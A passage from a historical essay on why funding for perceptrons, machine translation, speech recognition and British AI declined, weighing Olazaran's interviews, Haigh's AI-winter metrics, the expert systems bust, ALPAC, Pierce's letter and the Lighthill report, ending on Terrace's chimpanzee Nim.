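The decline in Rosenblatt's own funding is much harder to date. Olazaran found little information about his funding for the years after the Mark I and could not establish when ONR reduced its support. He relied mostly on the memories of two officials, Yovits and Marvin Denicoff. Yovits had managed Rosenblatt's grant in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Denicoff worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s and sometimes funded projects jointly with ARPA, so he also knew what ARPA was doing.

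Denicoff said that ONR at the time had funds "at the level of" $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands, or even millions. Rosenblatt never got that kind of money from ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" *Perceptrons* came out.

KubeDojo's online history *The Cold War Blank Check* reports that the head of ARPA's computing office started in October 1962 with about $11 million for computing and behavioral science, enough for 220 grants of $50,000. Comparing a whole budget with a single grant is unfair, but the difference in size helps explain why a refusal from ARPA was so serious. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), most federal support for AI came from ARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, so a researcher who wanted to build a large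 machine had few other places to ask.

Denicoff explained that ARPA turned Rosenblatt down because his work was more like traditional science and did not offer a large practical payoff. The SRI group's experience fits this explanation, because its robot did get ARPA money. Rosen recalled that the group's supporter in the Defense Department hoped for a mechanical spy that could secretly gather information, which Rosen thought was a foolish reason to fund the robot.

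Yovits gave a different reason. He thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the 1960s, and he wasn't sure what Rosenblatt would have done with more money. ONR had shown that the device worked in a simple way, and then people began to lose interest. Yovits also said that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance, because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. ONR worked with him anyway, but the lack of a clearance is unlikely to have helped him with other military funders.

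In the passages Olazaran quotes, neither official says that Minsky's arguments persuaded ONR to hold back. Denicoff had a more general theory that any funding program makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in the first few years. After that, he said, people always claim that one more year or one more million dollars would have done it. This is a sensible attitude for a funder with a small budget, but it would also have led ONR to turn down the researchers who eventually made neural networks work, since they needed about two more decades and far more computing power.

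O'Brien remembered larger sums. At a memorial tribute in July 1971, he said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in research grants, and that the money had since melted away "like summer snow". This is hard to reconcile with ONR grants of $50,000. O'Brien may have been counting the rat experiments and other projects, or Denicoff may have been thinking of a typical grant rather than everything Rosenblatt received. People tend to be generous at memorials, but O'Brien was also speaking 18 years before Denicoff, closer to the events.

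Denicoff said Rosenblatt's funding hit a ceiling well before 1969, but O'Brien said Rosenblatt had a lot of money until the last few years of the decade and then lost nearly all of it. O'Brien's account makes it more plausible that the book did some damage, though he called Rosenblatt a victim of the Mansfield Amendment and did not blame the book.

### The slowdown after 1965 and the Mansfield Amendment

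US science funding grew faster than ever before after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Congress created ARPA in response. ONR had a reputation for giving universities money with few conditions. The growth slowed sharply from about 1965, according to David Dickson's history of American science policy, which Olazaran follows here, and officials began asking for more direct returns. Rosenblatt received his first grants during the boom and was looking for money to expand just as the boom ended.

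The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, put this demand for returns into law by allowing the Defense Department to support only research with a direct relationship to a military need. Dickson attaches it to the Pentagon's budget for 1970, while some accounts of AI's history date it to 1973. The earlier date is right. KubeDojo identifies the amendment as section 203 of Public Law 91-121, of November 19, 1969. That date fell in the government's fiscal year 1970, which began in July 1969. O'Brien was also already complaining about the law in July 1971.

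The amendment came too late to explain why Widrow and SRI left the field, and it was in force for only the last 20 months of Rosenblatt's life. If his money disappeared over "a few years", as O'Brien said, some of it must have gone before the amendment passed. The slowdown from 1965 fits the dates better, but it affected all of American science and cannot by itself explain why perceptrons did so much worse than symbolic AI.

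The amendment may still have hurt Rosenblatt more than his rivals. He had always insisted that the perceptron was a model of the brain, an awkward claim to make to an agency that had to justify its spending by military need. The amendment also makes it difficult to measure any effect of the book on his funding, because both arrived in 1969 and either could explain a fall in his grants in 1970.

### The case that the critique mattered

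Minsky and Papert may still bear some responsibility, because their campaign against perceptrons began long before their book. Minsky had argued with Rosenblatt in public since the late 1950s and in print since 1961, and he and Papert started their joint study soon after Papert arrived at MIT in 1963. They spent years turning strong intuitions into proofs, and by the time they finished, other researchers knew the main arguments. The early neural network researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the critique had affected the field by the mid-1960s.

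The critics did want to influence where the money went. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were trying to get funding for bigger machines "but they didn't seem to be going anywhere", and that this was when he and Papert tried to work out what such machines could do. Papert had admitted something similar in 1988. In the book, Minsky and Papert described their motive as a "somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to stop a mistaken idea from spreading through engineering and AI. Yovits complained that people at MIT had disparaged everything Rosenblatt did and much of what ONR did to support him.

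The best evidence on whether opposition to perceptrons affected funding comes from SRI. Rosen said that he and his colleagues took between a year and a half and two years to sell their robot project to ARPA, partly because they had a background in perceptrons and had to convince "some of the people who didn't like perceptrons". This was in the mid-1960s, several years before the book. If that background made it harder to get money for a robot, a proposal to build more perceptrons would presumably have done worse. Rosen also said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", though he did not describe a particular grant that SRI lost.

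Researchers had reason to worry about their careers too. Nilsson recalled, in a passage that Liu reprints, that when he interviewed at SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him against joining the neural network project, saying the work was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Nilsson joined anyway. A field that colleagues regard as disreputable will lose some recruits even if its grants aren't cut.

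Stephen Grossberg, who began publishing neural network theory in the late 1960s, was a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975. He wrote in 1989 that he had met with "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert, and that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those decades could confirm how discouraging they were. His account deserves some weight because he was there at the time. But he was also a rival with a grievance, and hostility from colleagues does not show that funders refused money.

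In 1981 Minsky told the *New Yorker* that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He said the book was too good, because he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do, so ten years went by without another significant paper. In this explanation, the field ran out of tractable problems, and money played no part. The explanation applies only to the theory of single-layer perceptrons.

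### Testimony from 1989

Olazaran held his interviews about twenty years after the events, when Rosenblatt and Block were dead and neural network research was booming. The boom gave nearly everyone involved a reason to tell the story in a particular way. Neural network researchers were famous again and could say they had been right all along. Minsky and Papert had reissued *Perceptrons* the year before and were being attacked for holding back a successful technology. Yovits and Denicoff had turned down, or failed to enlarge, a program that now looked like a missed opportunity.

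People also misremember. Widrow said that Hoff left in 1965 or 1966 to join Intel, but Intel did not exist until 1968, so either the date or the destination is wrong. Minsky's figures grew over time. In 1969 he and Papert counted perhaps a hundred groups experimenting with perceptrons. By 1981 he spoke of several thousand papers, and in 1989 he told Olazaran that there were "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s.

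His explanation changed too. In 1981, before the boom, when perceptron research seemed to be over for good, he was happy to take credit for stopping it. In another part of his interview with Olazaran, which Liu quotes, he dismissed the story about ARPA as "just a myth" and said that the real problem was a lack of good ideas. Both explanations could be partly true, but by the time he gave the second, people were blaming him for ending the research.

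The most credible statements are the ones that went against the speaker's interests. Widrow could easily have blamed Minsky in 1989, and a sympathetic audience would have believed him, but he said he stopped because he couldn't solve the problem. Rosen disliked what Minsky had done to his project, but he and Nilsson both said the group's most critical problem was that it never found a way to train more than one layer. The Army contracts and the 1966 report confirm when SRI's work ended, so the order of events is fairly well established for these two groups.

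Interviews are much less useful for judging what would have happened otherwise. Rosen could report that ARPA's reviewers disliked perceptrons, but he could not know whether they would have funded a bigger Minos if Minsky had never written against perceptrons. The officials who made the decisions may no longer have remembered what had influenced them.

### Cause, last push or later explanation

Most of the money and people had left neural networks before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, which counts against the usual story that the book caused the decline. Widrow had changed direction by about 1966, the Army had stopped paying for Minos, and Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt's attempts to get larger grants had failed well before the book. The book may have cost Rosenblatt money in his last two years, but of the three, only he still had perceptron funding when it came out.

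Olazaran calls the book the "last push". On this reading, the field was already in crisis, and *Perceptrons* turned that crisis into a settled judgment that nobody was in a position to challenge. Widrow thought the theorems were irrelevant but did not want to return to a controversial field. The SRI researchers now worked in symbolic AI. Block had replied for Rosenblatt's side in a review, but he mostly asked for patience. By 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own theory of intelligence.

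This explains why so few people returned to neural networks. The theorems can't be the whole reason, because researchers in Europe and Japan could read them too. Olazaran names several who worked on neural networks through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. He says activity held up better in Europe than in the United States. But the European work was mostly about biology and psychology, so its researchers were not competing with symbolic AI for the same grants, and an argument that perceptrons made poor AI would not have worried their funders much.

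*Perceptrons* is hard to single out as the "last push" because several others came at about the same time. Rosenblatt died two years after the book came out. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had written the founding paper on artificial neural networks in 1943, both died in 1969. The Mansfield Amendment passed that November. Digital computers had become cheaper and faster, which suited symbolic AI and made purpose-built machines like Tobermory look obsolete. Even without the book, American neural network research would very probably still have been small in 1972.

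Paul Werbos got little help when he worked out a form of backpropagation for his Harvard doctorate in 1971 or 1972. According to Liu's summary of Werbos's own account, Minsky told him that biologists regarded neurons as on-off devices and that nobody would believe the two of them if they said otherwise. Werbos lost his funding and lived for a while on soybean and chicken-neck soup. He got his doctorate but did not manage to publish the method until 1982. Nobody in his story mentions *Perceptrons*, although his treatment otherwise looks like closure. One of the people who turned him away was Grossberg, who said the idea was either old or wrong.

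Another possibility is that people began blaming the book only later. Michael Arbib, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, believed that funding priorities and fashions in computer science departments had moved toward symbolic AI before the book came out. Blaming one book makes a better story than describing a gradual loss of interest, and that story was especially useful in the 1980s to people who had to explain why anyone should return to an abandoned idea. Papert complained that *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 volumes that led the revival, slipped into the tone of a fairy tale when describing "Minsky and Papert's day".

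But the story is older than the revival. Minsky had taken credit for stopping the field in 1981, when few people wanted to hear about neural networks, and Rosen's account of ARPA's reviewers concerns the mid-1960s. The evidence best fits a modified version of Olazaran's view, in which the critique mattered more than the book did. Neural network researchers ran into a problem they could not solve, funding tightened, and Minsky's arguments gave the best-financed agency a reason to fund his side of the field. How much his arguments contributed is a guess, because Widrow's testimony suggests that the technical failure alone would have been enough to drive him out.

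A year-by-year list of Rosenblatt's grants would help a great deal. If most of the decline in his funding came between 1965 and 1968, *Perceptrons* could not have caused it, although the arguments that went into the book might have. If his funding held up until 1969 and then collapsed, the usual story that the book ended it would be much harder to dismiss, and the next step would be to look for the reviewers' reports.

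## What membership and publication counts say about an AI winter

An AI winter is supposed to have affected a whole field, so how many people worked in AI, how much they published and how often others wrote about them are better evidence of one than a record of Rosenblatt's grants, which would show only when one laboratory lost its money. People use the term "AI winter" for at least four declines, which affected different groups at different times.

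| Decline | Period | Who lost out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in the United States | Mid-1960s to early 1980s | Groups like those of Rosenblatt, Widrow and SRI |
| AI in Britain | After 1973 | University laboratories, above all Edinburgh's |
| American laboratories that depended on ARPA | Mid-1970s | A few leading centers of symbolic AI |
| AI as a whole | Late 1980s to about 2010 | Start-ups and corporate AI groups, then university researchers |

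American neural network research shrank while ARPA was funding symbolic AI generously, so its decline was not part of a general slump in AI. The British cuts followed a hostile report by the mathematician James Lighthill. American laboratories lost funding in the 1970s because ARPA, which had become DARPA, wanted its money to serve a clearer military purpose. SRI, for example, lost its funding for the robot Shakey.

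### Did AI shrink in the 1970s?

Many histories combine the British and American cuts into a "first AI winter" lasting from 1974 to 1980. Haigh argued in 2023 that this winter never happened. He looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by just under 20 percent a year before 1973 and just over 20 percent a year afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

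Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually describe as a golden age for AI, but rose steadily through the 1970s.

ARPA's big, informal contracts went to only a few laboratories, and he thinks the story of a 1970s winter caught on because people from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile AI was spreading to many less famous universities, whose researchers had never had that kind of money to lose.

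SIGART membership and mentions in books are weak measures of a field's health. Nobody needed a grant to join SIGART, so a laboratory could lose half its budget without SIGART losing a member. SIGART's bulletin also later described part of the AI community as a "diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who thought AI might be relevant to them. Mentions in books are an even weaker measure, because a book attacking AI counts as much as a book praising it.

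Computer science was also growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Haigh's next article on AI's history, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). SIGART's membership grew between five- and sixfold from 1969 to 1978, so AI may only have kept its share of the discipline.

Haigh calls his figures a first step, and they don't show what happened to grants at MIT or Stanford. But they are good evidence against a general collapse, because they show that interest in AI was growing even if its most famous laboratories were struggling.

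*A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013) also found no winter. It counted AI papers in the database of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and reported steady exponential growth. This adds little to Haigh's case. Its printed growth formula would give more than 10³³ papers for 2013, though the figure falls to a plausible 75,000 or so if the formula's 1.156 is really a yearly growth factor. The curve also shows no slump in the 1990s, when AI did slump by other measures, so a count like this may be bad at detecting winters.

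None of these figures counts neural networks separately, and the AI that was growing had largely excluded them. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used textbook, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialized in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's popular 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. A student could easily have finished an AI course around 1980 without learning that anyone still worked on neural networks.

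### Neural network research after 1969

Minsky's remark that ten years passed without another significant paper is wrong about neural networks as a whole.

| Researcher | Main base in the 1970s | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Teuvo Kohonen | Helsinki | Associative memory |
| James Anderson | Brown University, Rhode Island | Associative memory |
| Christoph von der Malsburg | Göttingen, Germany | How connections between nerve cells organize themselves into maps |
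| Kunihiko Fukushima | Tokyo | Multilayer networks that recognize patterns |
| Shun-ichi Amari | Tokyo | Mathematical theory of learning in networks |
| Stephen Grossberg | MIT, then Boston University | Networks that learn without a trainer |

Kohonen and Anderson published similar designs for an associative memory in 1972. The network stores pairs of patterns, such as a face and a name, and should produce the second when it receives the first. Write xᵢ for the activity of input i and yⱼ for the activity of output j. Each pair adds xᵢyⱼ to the weight between them, so the final weight is the sum over all the pairs:

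wᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢyⱼ.

Suppose pattern A is (1, 1, −1, −1) and pattern B is (1, −1, 1, −1), and a single output should be positive for A and negative for B. Adding A and subtracting B gives the weights (0, 2, −2, 0). Pattern A then produces 2 + 2 = 4, and pattern B produces −2 − 2 = −4. The network has learned both patterns in one pass, without correcting any mistakes. This works perfectly here because A and B are unrelated (their point-by-point products add up to 0), but similar patterns interfere with each other.

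All the memories share the same weights, so damage blurs every memory a little without erasing any one of them. Rosenblatt held a similar view of memory in 1958. The network has only one layer of adjustable weights, so the theorems in *Perceptrons* apply to it, but Kohonen and Anderson were not trying to compute parity.

Fukushima worked on the multilayer networks that Minsky and Papert had expected to be sterile. His 1980 neocognitron could recognize a character shifted to a different part of the picture, which Rosenblatt's simple perceptrons could not do.

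The number of people involved is harder to establish. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, thought there were perhaps no more than a few hundred neural network researchers worldwide in the early 1970s. Minsky and Papert's estimate of a hundred perceptron groups also comes to a few hundred people, at three or four per group, so the worldwide total may not have fallen much. But both numbers are guesses, and the number in the United States could have fallen steeply even if the worldwide total was stable.

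A yearly count of neural network papers or theses from 1960 to 1985 would be much better evidence. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) includes a timeline comparing neural networks with symbolic AI in Web of Science, a large database of scientific publications. The timeline is not a substitute for a yearly count of papers, because it counts cited publications and so tracks influence rather than how much people were writing at the time. Its search terms for neural networks also include "perceptron" and "deep learning" but not "associative memory", the subject of much of the work in the 1970s.

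Rappa and Debackere also asked researchers why they had entered the field. Of the 720 who answered in 1990, they classed a quarter as "pioneers", who had started before neural networks were respectable. The pioneers reported being less influenced by the availability of funding and the opinions of leading researchers than later arrivals did. Among university researchers, nearly 70 percent of the pioneers had entered the field as students, compared with about 54 percent of the others. This suggests that a few stubborn students can keep an unfashionable field going. But the survey only reached people who were publishing in 1988 and 1989, so it left out anyone who had quit for lack of money.

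### The expert systems boom

The collapse of the late 1980s fits the idea of an AI winter much better. It began with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying "if this, then that" rules, which programmers wrote after interviewing the specialist. The most famous commercial example was XCON, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

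Governments provided much of the money, mostly because they feared falling behind. In October 1981 Japan launched the Fifth Generation Project, a ten-year, $850 million computing program that emphasized AI. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, warned Americans that they would lose the computer industry to Japan as they had lost television manufacturing. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. Britain and Europe started their own programs.

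MCC, an American industrial consortium, backed Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could reason with. Haigh says Cyc received 400 researchers and more than $500 million, though those figures sound more like totals for the whole consortium.

Companies were enthusiastic too. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates that investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985. IBM, General Motors and other large firms built systems for their own use. Start-ups sold expensive workstations designed to run LISP, and "shells", which were expert systems without the rules. Peter Hart, who had moved from SRI's robot project into expert systems, remembered that a new company seemed to start every week.

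The shells were a poor business because most of the cost of an expert system was in working out the rules, and the customer still had to do that. The rules then needed constant maintenance. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. The programs were unreliable whenever a case fell outside their rules. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the LISP machines. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing.

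Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had warned of something like this at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, Japan gave up, every start-up went out of business and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. People only later applied the term to the 1970s.

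### How long the winter lasted

Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024) reports conference attendance, and *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measures the share of news articles that discussed AI. These figures, together with book mentions and the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, suggest that recovery took about two decades.

| Measure | Start of the decline | Lowest point | Recovery |
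|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Complete by the early 2010s |
| Share of news articles discussing AI | About 1987 | 1995 | Sharp rise from late 2009 |
| Mentions of AI in books | After a peak in the 1980s | Still falling in 2010 | After 2010 |
| Turing Awards for AI | After 1994 | None from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |

The word counts make the damage look worse than it was, because many people renamed their projects, as McDermott had predicted everybody would. For example, companies that had sold rule-based programs as expert systems in the 1980s could sell the same idea as "business logic" in the 1990s. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs. South Korea largely escaped the slump, and its AI funding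 and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

This is a better example of boom and bust than neural networks in the 1960s. Investors put in far more money than Rosenblatt ever received, expected particular products, and stopped paying when those products disappointed them. The timing is also much clearer.

No single publication caused the bust. McDermott's warning is the nearest equivalent to *Perceptrons*, but conference attendance peaked two years after he gave it. He was respected in the field, so his audience had good reason to listen, but AI still had plenty of funding, and funders changed their minds when they saw the results.

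Haigh's comparison with relational databases supports this explanation. Like expert systems, relational databases began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical, and start-ups with close ties to universities, including Oracle, brought them to market. Relational databases became standard in large companies, but expert systems struggled because most customers could not build up the skills to use them well. Both technologies met with hype and skepticism, so neither reaction can explain why only expert systems collapsed.

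The variety of funders did not save expert systems either. Several governments and many companies were funding the same technology, and some governments had joined mainly because Japan had. When the technology failed to deliver, they had the same reason to stop funding it.

### The return of neural networks

Neural networks came back just as expert systems were failing. In 1979, James Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton organized a small meeting in La Jolla, California, for people doing similar work without knowing about each other. Two years later, a group including the psychologist David Rumelhart formed at the University of California, San Diego. It published the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes in 1986, the year backpropagation became widely known. According to Haigh, the revival took place largely outside the elite AI community of MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Hinton was then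 at Carnegie Mellon but soon left for Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defense program.

The field then grew very quickly. In *Explorations in Bibliometric Historiography*, McCain (2005) dates its return as a visible field to about 1984. She clustered heavily cited works that later papers cited together, and the number of neural network clusters rose eightfold between 1989 and 1990. Popular Science reported that a meeting in San Diego had drawn 2,000 people and that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks. Pennisi reported in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that some courses had to turn students away. Rappa and Debackere found more than 3,000 researchers in the publications of 1988 and 1989.

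DARPA, which had once turned Rosenblatt down, came under pressure to take part. The armed services were starting their own projects, and Europe and Japan were advertising national programs. In the introduction to its 1988 study of the field, DARPA wrote that some people saw only old ideas and promises in neural networks, while others saw a new era in computing. The study recommended spending $400 million over eight years.

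That November, the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1988) reported that DARPA would spend $33 million over 17 months and then decide whether to continue. This was about $23 million a year, less than half the recommended rate.

Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite the revival. They did have commercial uses before then, and by 1996 a Bell Labs network that read handwritten digits was part of commercial check-reading machines. People who worked on neural networks often preferred to call their subject machine learning, because "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation and supporters of symbolic AI still ran the main AI societies.

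In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee, but few were interested. The following year, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a multilayer network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image recognition competition, where it easily beat programs that other teams had been refining for years.

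## Other critiques of a field, and whether funding followed

People blame single publications for the decline of other fields too. Machine translation lost most of its American funding after a government committee reported on it in 1966, and British AI lost much of its support after the Lighthill report of 1973. People tell similar stories about speech recognition and attempts to teach language to apes. In each case a well-known critique appeared and money became scarce, but the critics had very different relationships with the funders. By contrast, symbolic AI continued to receive funding even though the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked it from 1965 on.

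### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1964, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded machine translation for about a decade, mainly to read Russian documents. That April, their joint group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories (Hutchins, 1996, *ALPAC*). Two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. No member was still active in the field, though the committee heard evidence from people who were.

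The committee accepted two reasons for funding such research. It might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it might clearly promise to save money or meet a practical need. The committee decided that only the second reason applied to machine translation, and it found very little need. The government had about 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in a typical month, and it had no unfilled posts for translators.

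Machine translation did not look cheap either. Let H be the cost of a human translation, M the cost of an unedited machine translation, and r the cost of one person's time reading the human version. The committee assumed that the machine version took twice as long to read. With N readers, human translation is therefore cheaper when

H + Nr < M + 2Nr, or N > (H − M)/r.

By the committee's figures, the break-even point was about 20 readers. An editor could correct the machine's output first, but would have to know Russian, so the committee thought the agencies might as well hire more translators.

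The committee was less fair about quality. It compared recent output from four systems with a dozen sentences from a 1954 demonstration and observed that the 1954 sentences were more readable. But the 1954 system could handle only a small set of sentences chosen for it, and two of the four newer systems were still prototypes. The committee also quoted at length from one translator who disliked editing machine output, although of the 22 translators in its test, eight found editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same.

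ALPAC put the government's spending on machine translation over ten years at $20 million. Hutchins thinks American research in the field received closer to $12–13 million, because much of the military money probably went into computer equipment. Substantial federal funding then disappeared for about 20 years. Church and Liberman (2021) report in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the field's professional society had dropped "Machine Translation" from its name by 1968.

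But the decline had begun before the committee reported. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown's received no money after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Projects at Wayne State and Texas continued after the report, until 1972 and 1975 respectively. Hutchins (2014) writes that the sponsors set up ALPAC because they were already worried about the lack of progress. That worry could also have led them to cut funding.

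In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) called the funding cuts "timely" because existing programs had largely exhausted the methods then available. He still considered ALPAC's conclusion not strictly justified, because scientists at two laboratories with working systems had chosen machine translation over human translation when offered both.

The main arguments were also old. Hirst (2013) points out that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had once worked on machine translation, had reached ALPAC's conclusion six years earlier. His best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". To translate it, a computer has to know that a box can fit inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel had prepared a version of his survey for ONR in 1959, so at least one funder knew his views. Some projects closed in the next few years, but the agencies kept funding the field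 until they had a committee of their own.

### Pierce's letter on speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He was then a senior research executive at Bell Labs, where he had supervised the team that developed the transistor. He wrote in the abstract that the field had glamour and money but less glamorous results (reprinted in IEEE, 2021). He was much ruder in the letter itself, where he wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Liberman quotes this passage in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the researcher who led IBM's work on speech.

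Pierce also argued that a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English, because people don't hear every word clearly and fill in the rest from what they know about the language and the subject. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons. He called this work "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything from it.

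Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, connects this directly to Pierce's view that the research was pointless, and says that a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted the work some years later. Pierce had left Bell Labs in 1971.

Liberman also thinks the letter did even more damage than ALPAC, and that Pierce's two interventions halted most American research on machine translation and speech recognition. This is hard to reconcile with what other funders did. Pierce could stop the work at Bell Labs, but ARPA started a five-year program on speech understanding in 1971, and IBM hired Jelinek to work on speech recognition in 1972. Liberman may be right that most other companies and academics limited themselves to small problems, such as recognizing isolated words from one speaker, or stayed out of the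 field. But the ARPA and IBM projects were two of the most ambitious American efforts of the 1970s, and both began within three years of the letter.

ARPA's speech program ended in 1976. Carnegie Mellon had built a system that met the goal of understanding sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, but ARPA did not continue at that scale. BBN, a research company near Boston, had also taken part. John Makhoul's chapter on BBN's speech work in *A Culture of Innovation* has a section called "Scrambling for work" and dates the company's return to speech recognition to 1984. So speech researchers had a funding drought, but the worst of it at BBN came long after Pierce's letter.

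The field recovered partly by answering his complaint about experiments. In a DARPA program that began in 1986, every group trained its system on the same recordings and took the same test. The usual score was the word error rate,

(S + D + I)/N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words actually spoken. A system that gets 5 words wrong, misses 2 and adds 3 in a passage of 100 words has an error rate of 10 percent. Researchers disliked the frequent tests at first, and some felt they were back in kindergarten. But the scores showed steady progress, which helped DARPA justify the money even before anyone had a successful product.

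The same approach helped machine translation. Earning My Turns (2008), by a language researcher, argues that measurable progress in speech recognition "finally undid ALPAC" and brought DARPA's money back to translation. Commercial interest had returned earlier. For example, the German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978.

### Lighthill and British AI

British university scientists depended heavily on the Science Research Council. In September 1971 its head, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill about a review of AI. McCarthy wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the council wanted help deciding on AI grant requests. Lighthill was a famous expert on fluid dynamics and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he worked on the review for 39 days, at £12.60 a day.

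Lighthill divided the field into industrial automation, computer-based study of the brain, and work meant to connect the two, which he took to be mainly robot building. He saw value in much of the automation and brain research but thought the robot work had achieved little. He also doubted that AI was a single field.

One of Lighthill's technical objections was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program must consider ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much work, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. He used this to explain why progress in proving theorems by computer had been disappointing, even though he counted that work as part of automation.

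Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, was the obvious target. Thomas Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that the council specifically intended to justify withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory. Agar agrees that the council steered Lighthill early on, but he also argues that the criticisms followed from a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both could be true, since a funder can choose a reviewer who already holds the view it wants.

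The laboratory also had internal troubles. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes quarrels over administration and access to computers. Richard Gregory, one of the laboratory's leaders, left in 1970. Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers, and the council seems to have worried about the cost. When the council invited replies to Lighthill, Michie defended the work and asked for more money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, his colleague at Edinburgh, sided with Lighthill.

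Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the Lighthill report. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974, and Michie lost influence at Edinburgh. Lighthill later claimed that AI there had flourished because of the reorganization. He was hardly neutral, but his comment suggests that the council and the university wanted to deal with Michie as well as with AI. Haigh thinks it is unclear how, or whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused cuts in other countries.

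British AI did not recover for about ten years. In 1982 Roger Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended more staff and better facilities for Edinburgh. The following year the government launched the Alvey program, a large investment in computing, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation Project.

### Terrace and the signing apes

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee in 1973. He named the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky after Noam Chomsky, the linguist who held that only humans have language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner had already reported that their chimpanzee Washoe could combine signs. Terrace hoped to show that Nim could make sentences.

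Nim learned about 125 signs, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations. Some had a regular order, with "more" usually coming first, and for a while Terrace believed he had found a simple grammar. He changed his mind after studying videotapes. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, published in *Science* in November 1979, he and three colleagues reported that Nim mostly signed just after a teacher signed to him. About 40 percent of what Nim signed repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. A child's sentences grow longer with age, but Nim's still averaged fewer than two signs, and his longest, at 16, was a repetitive request for an orange.

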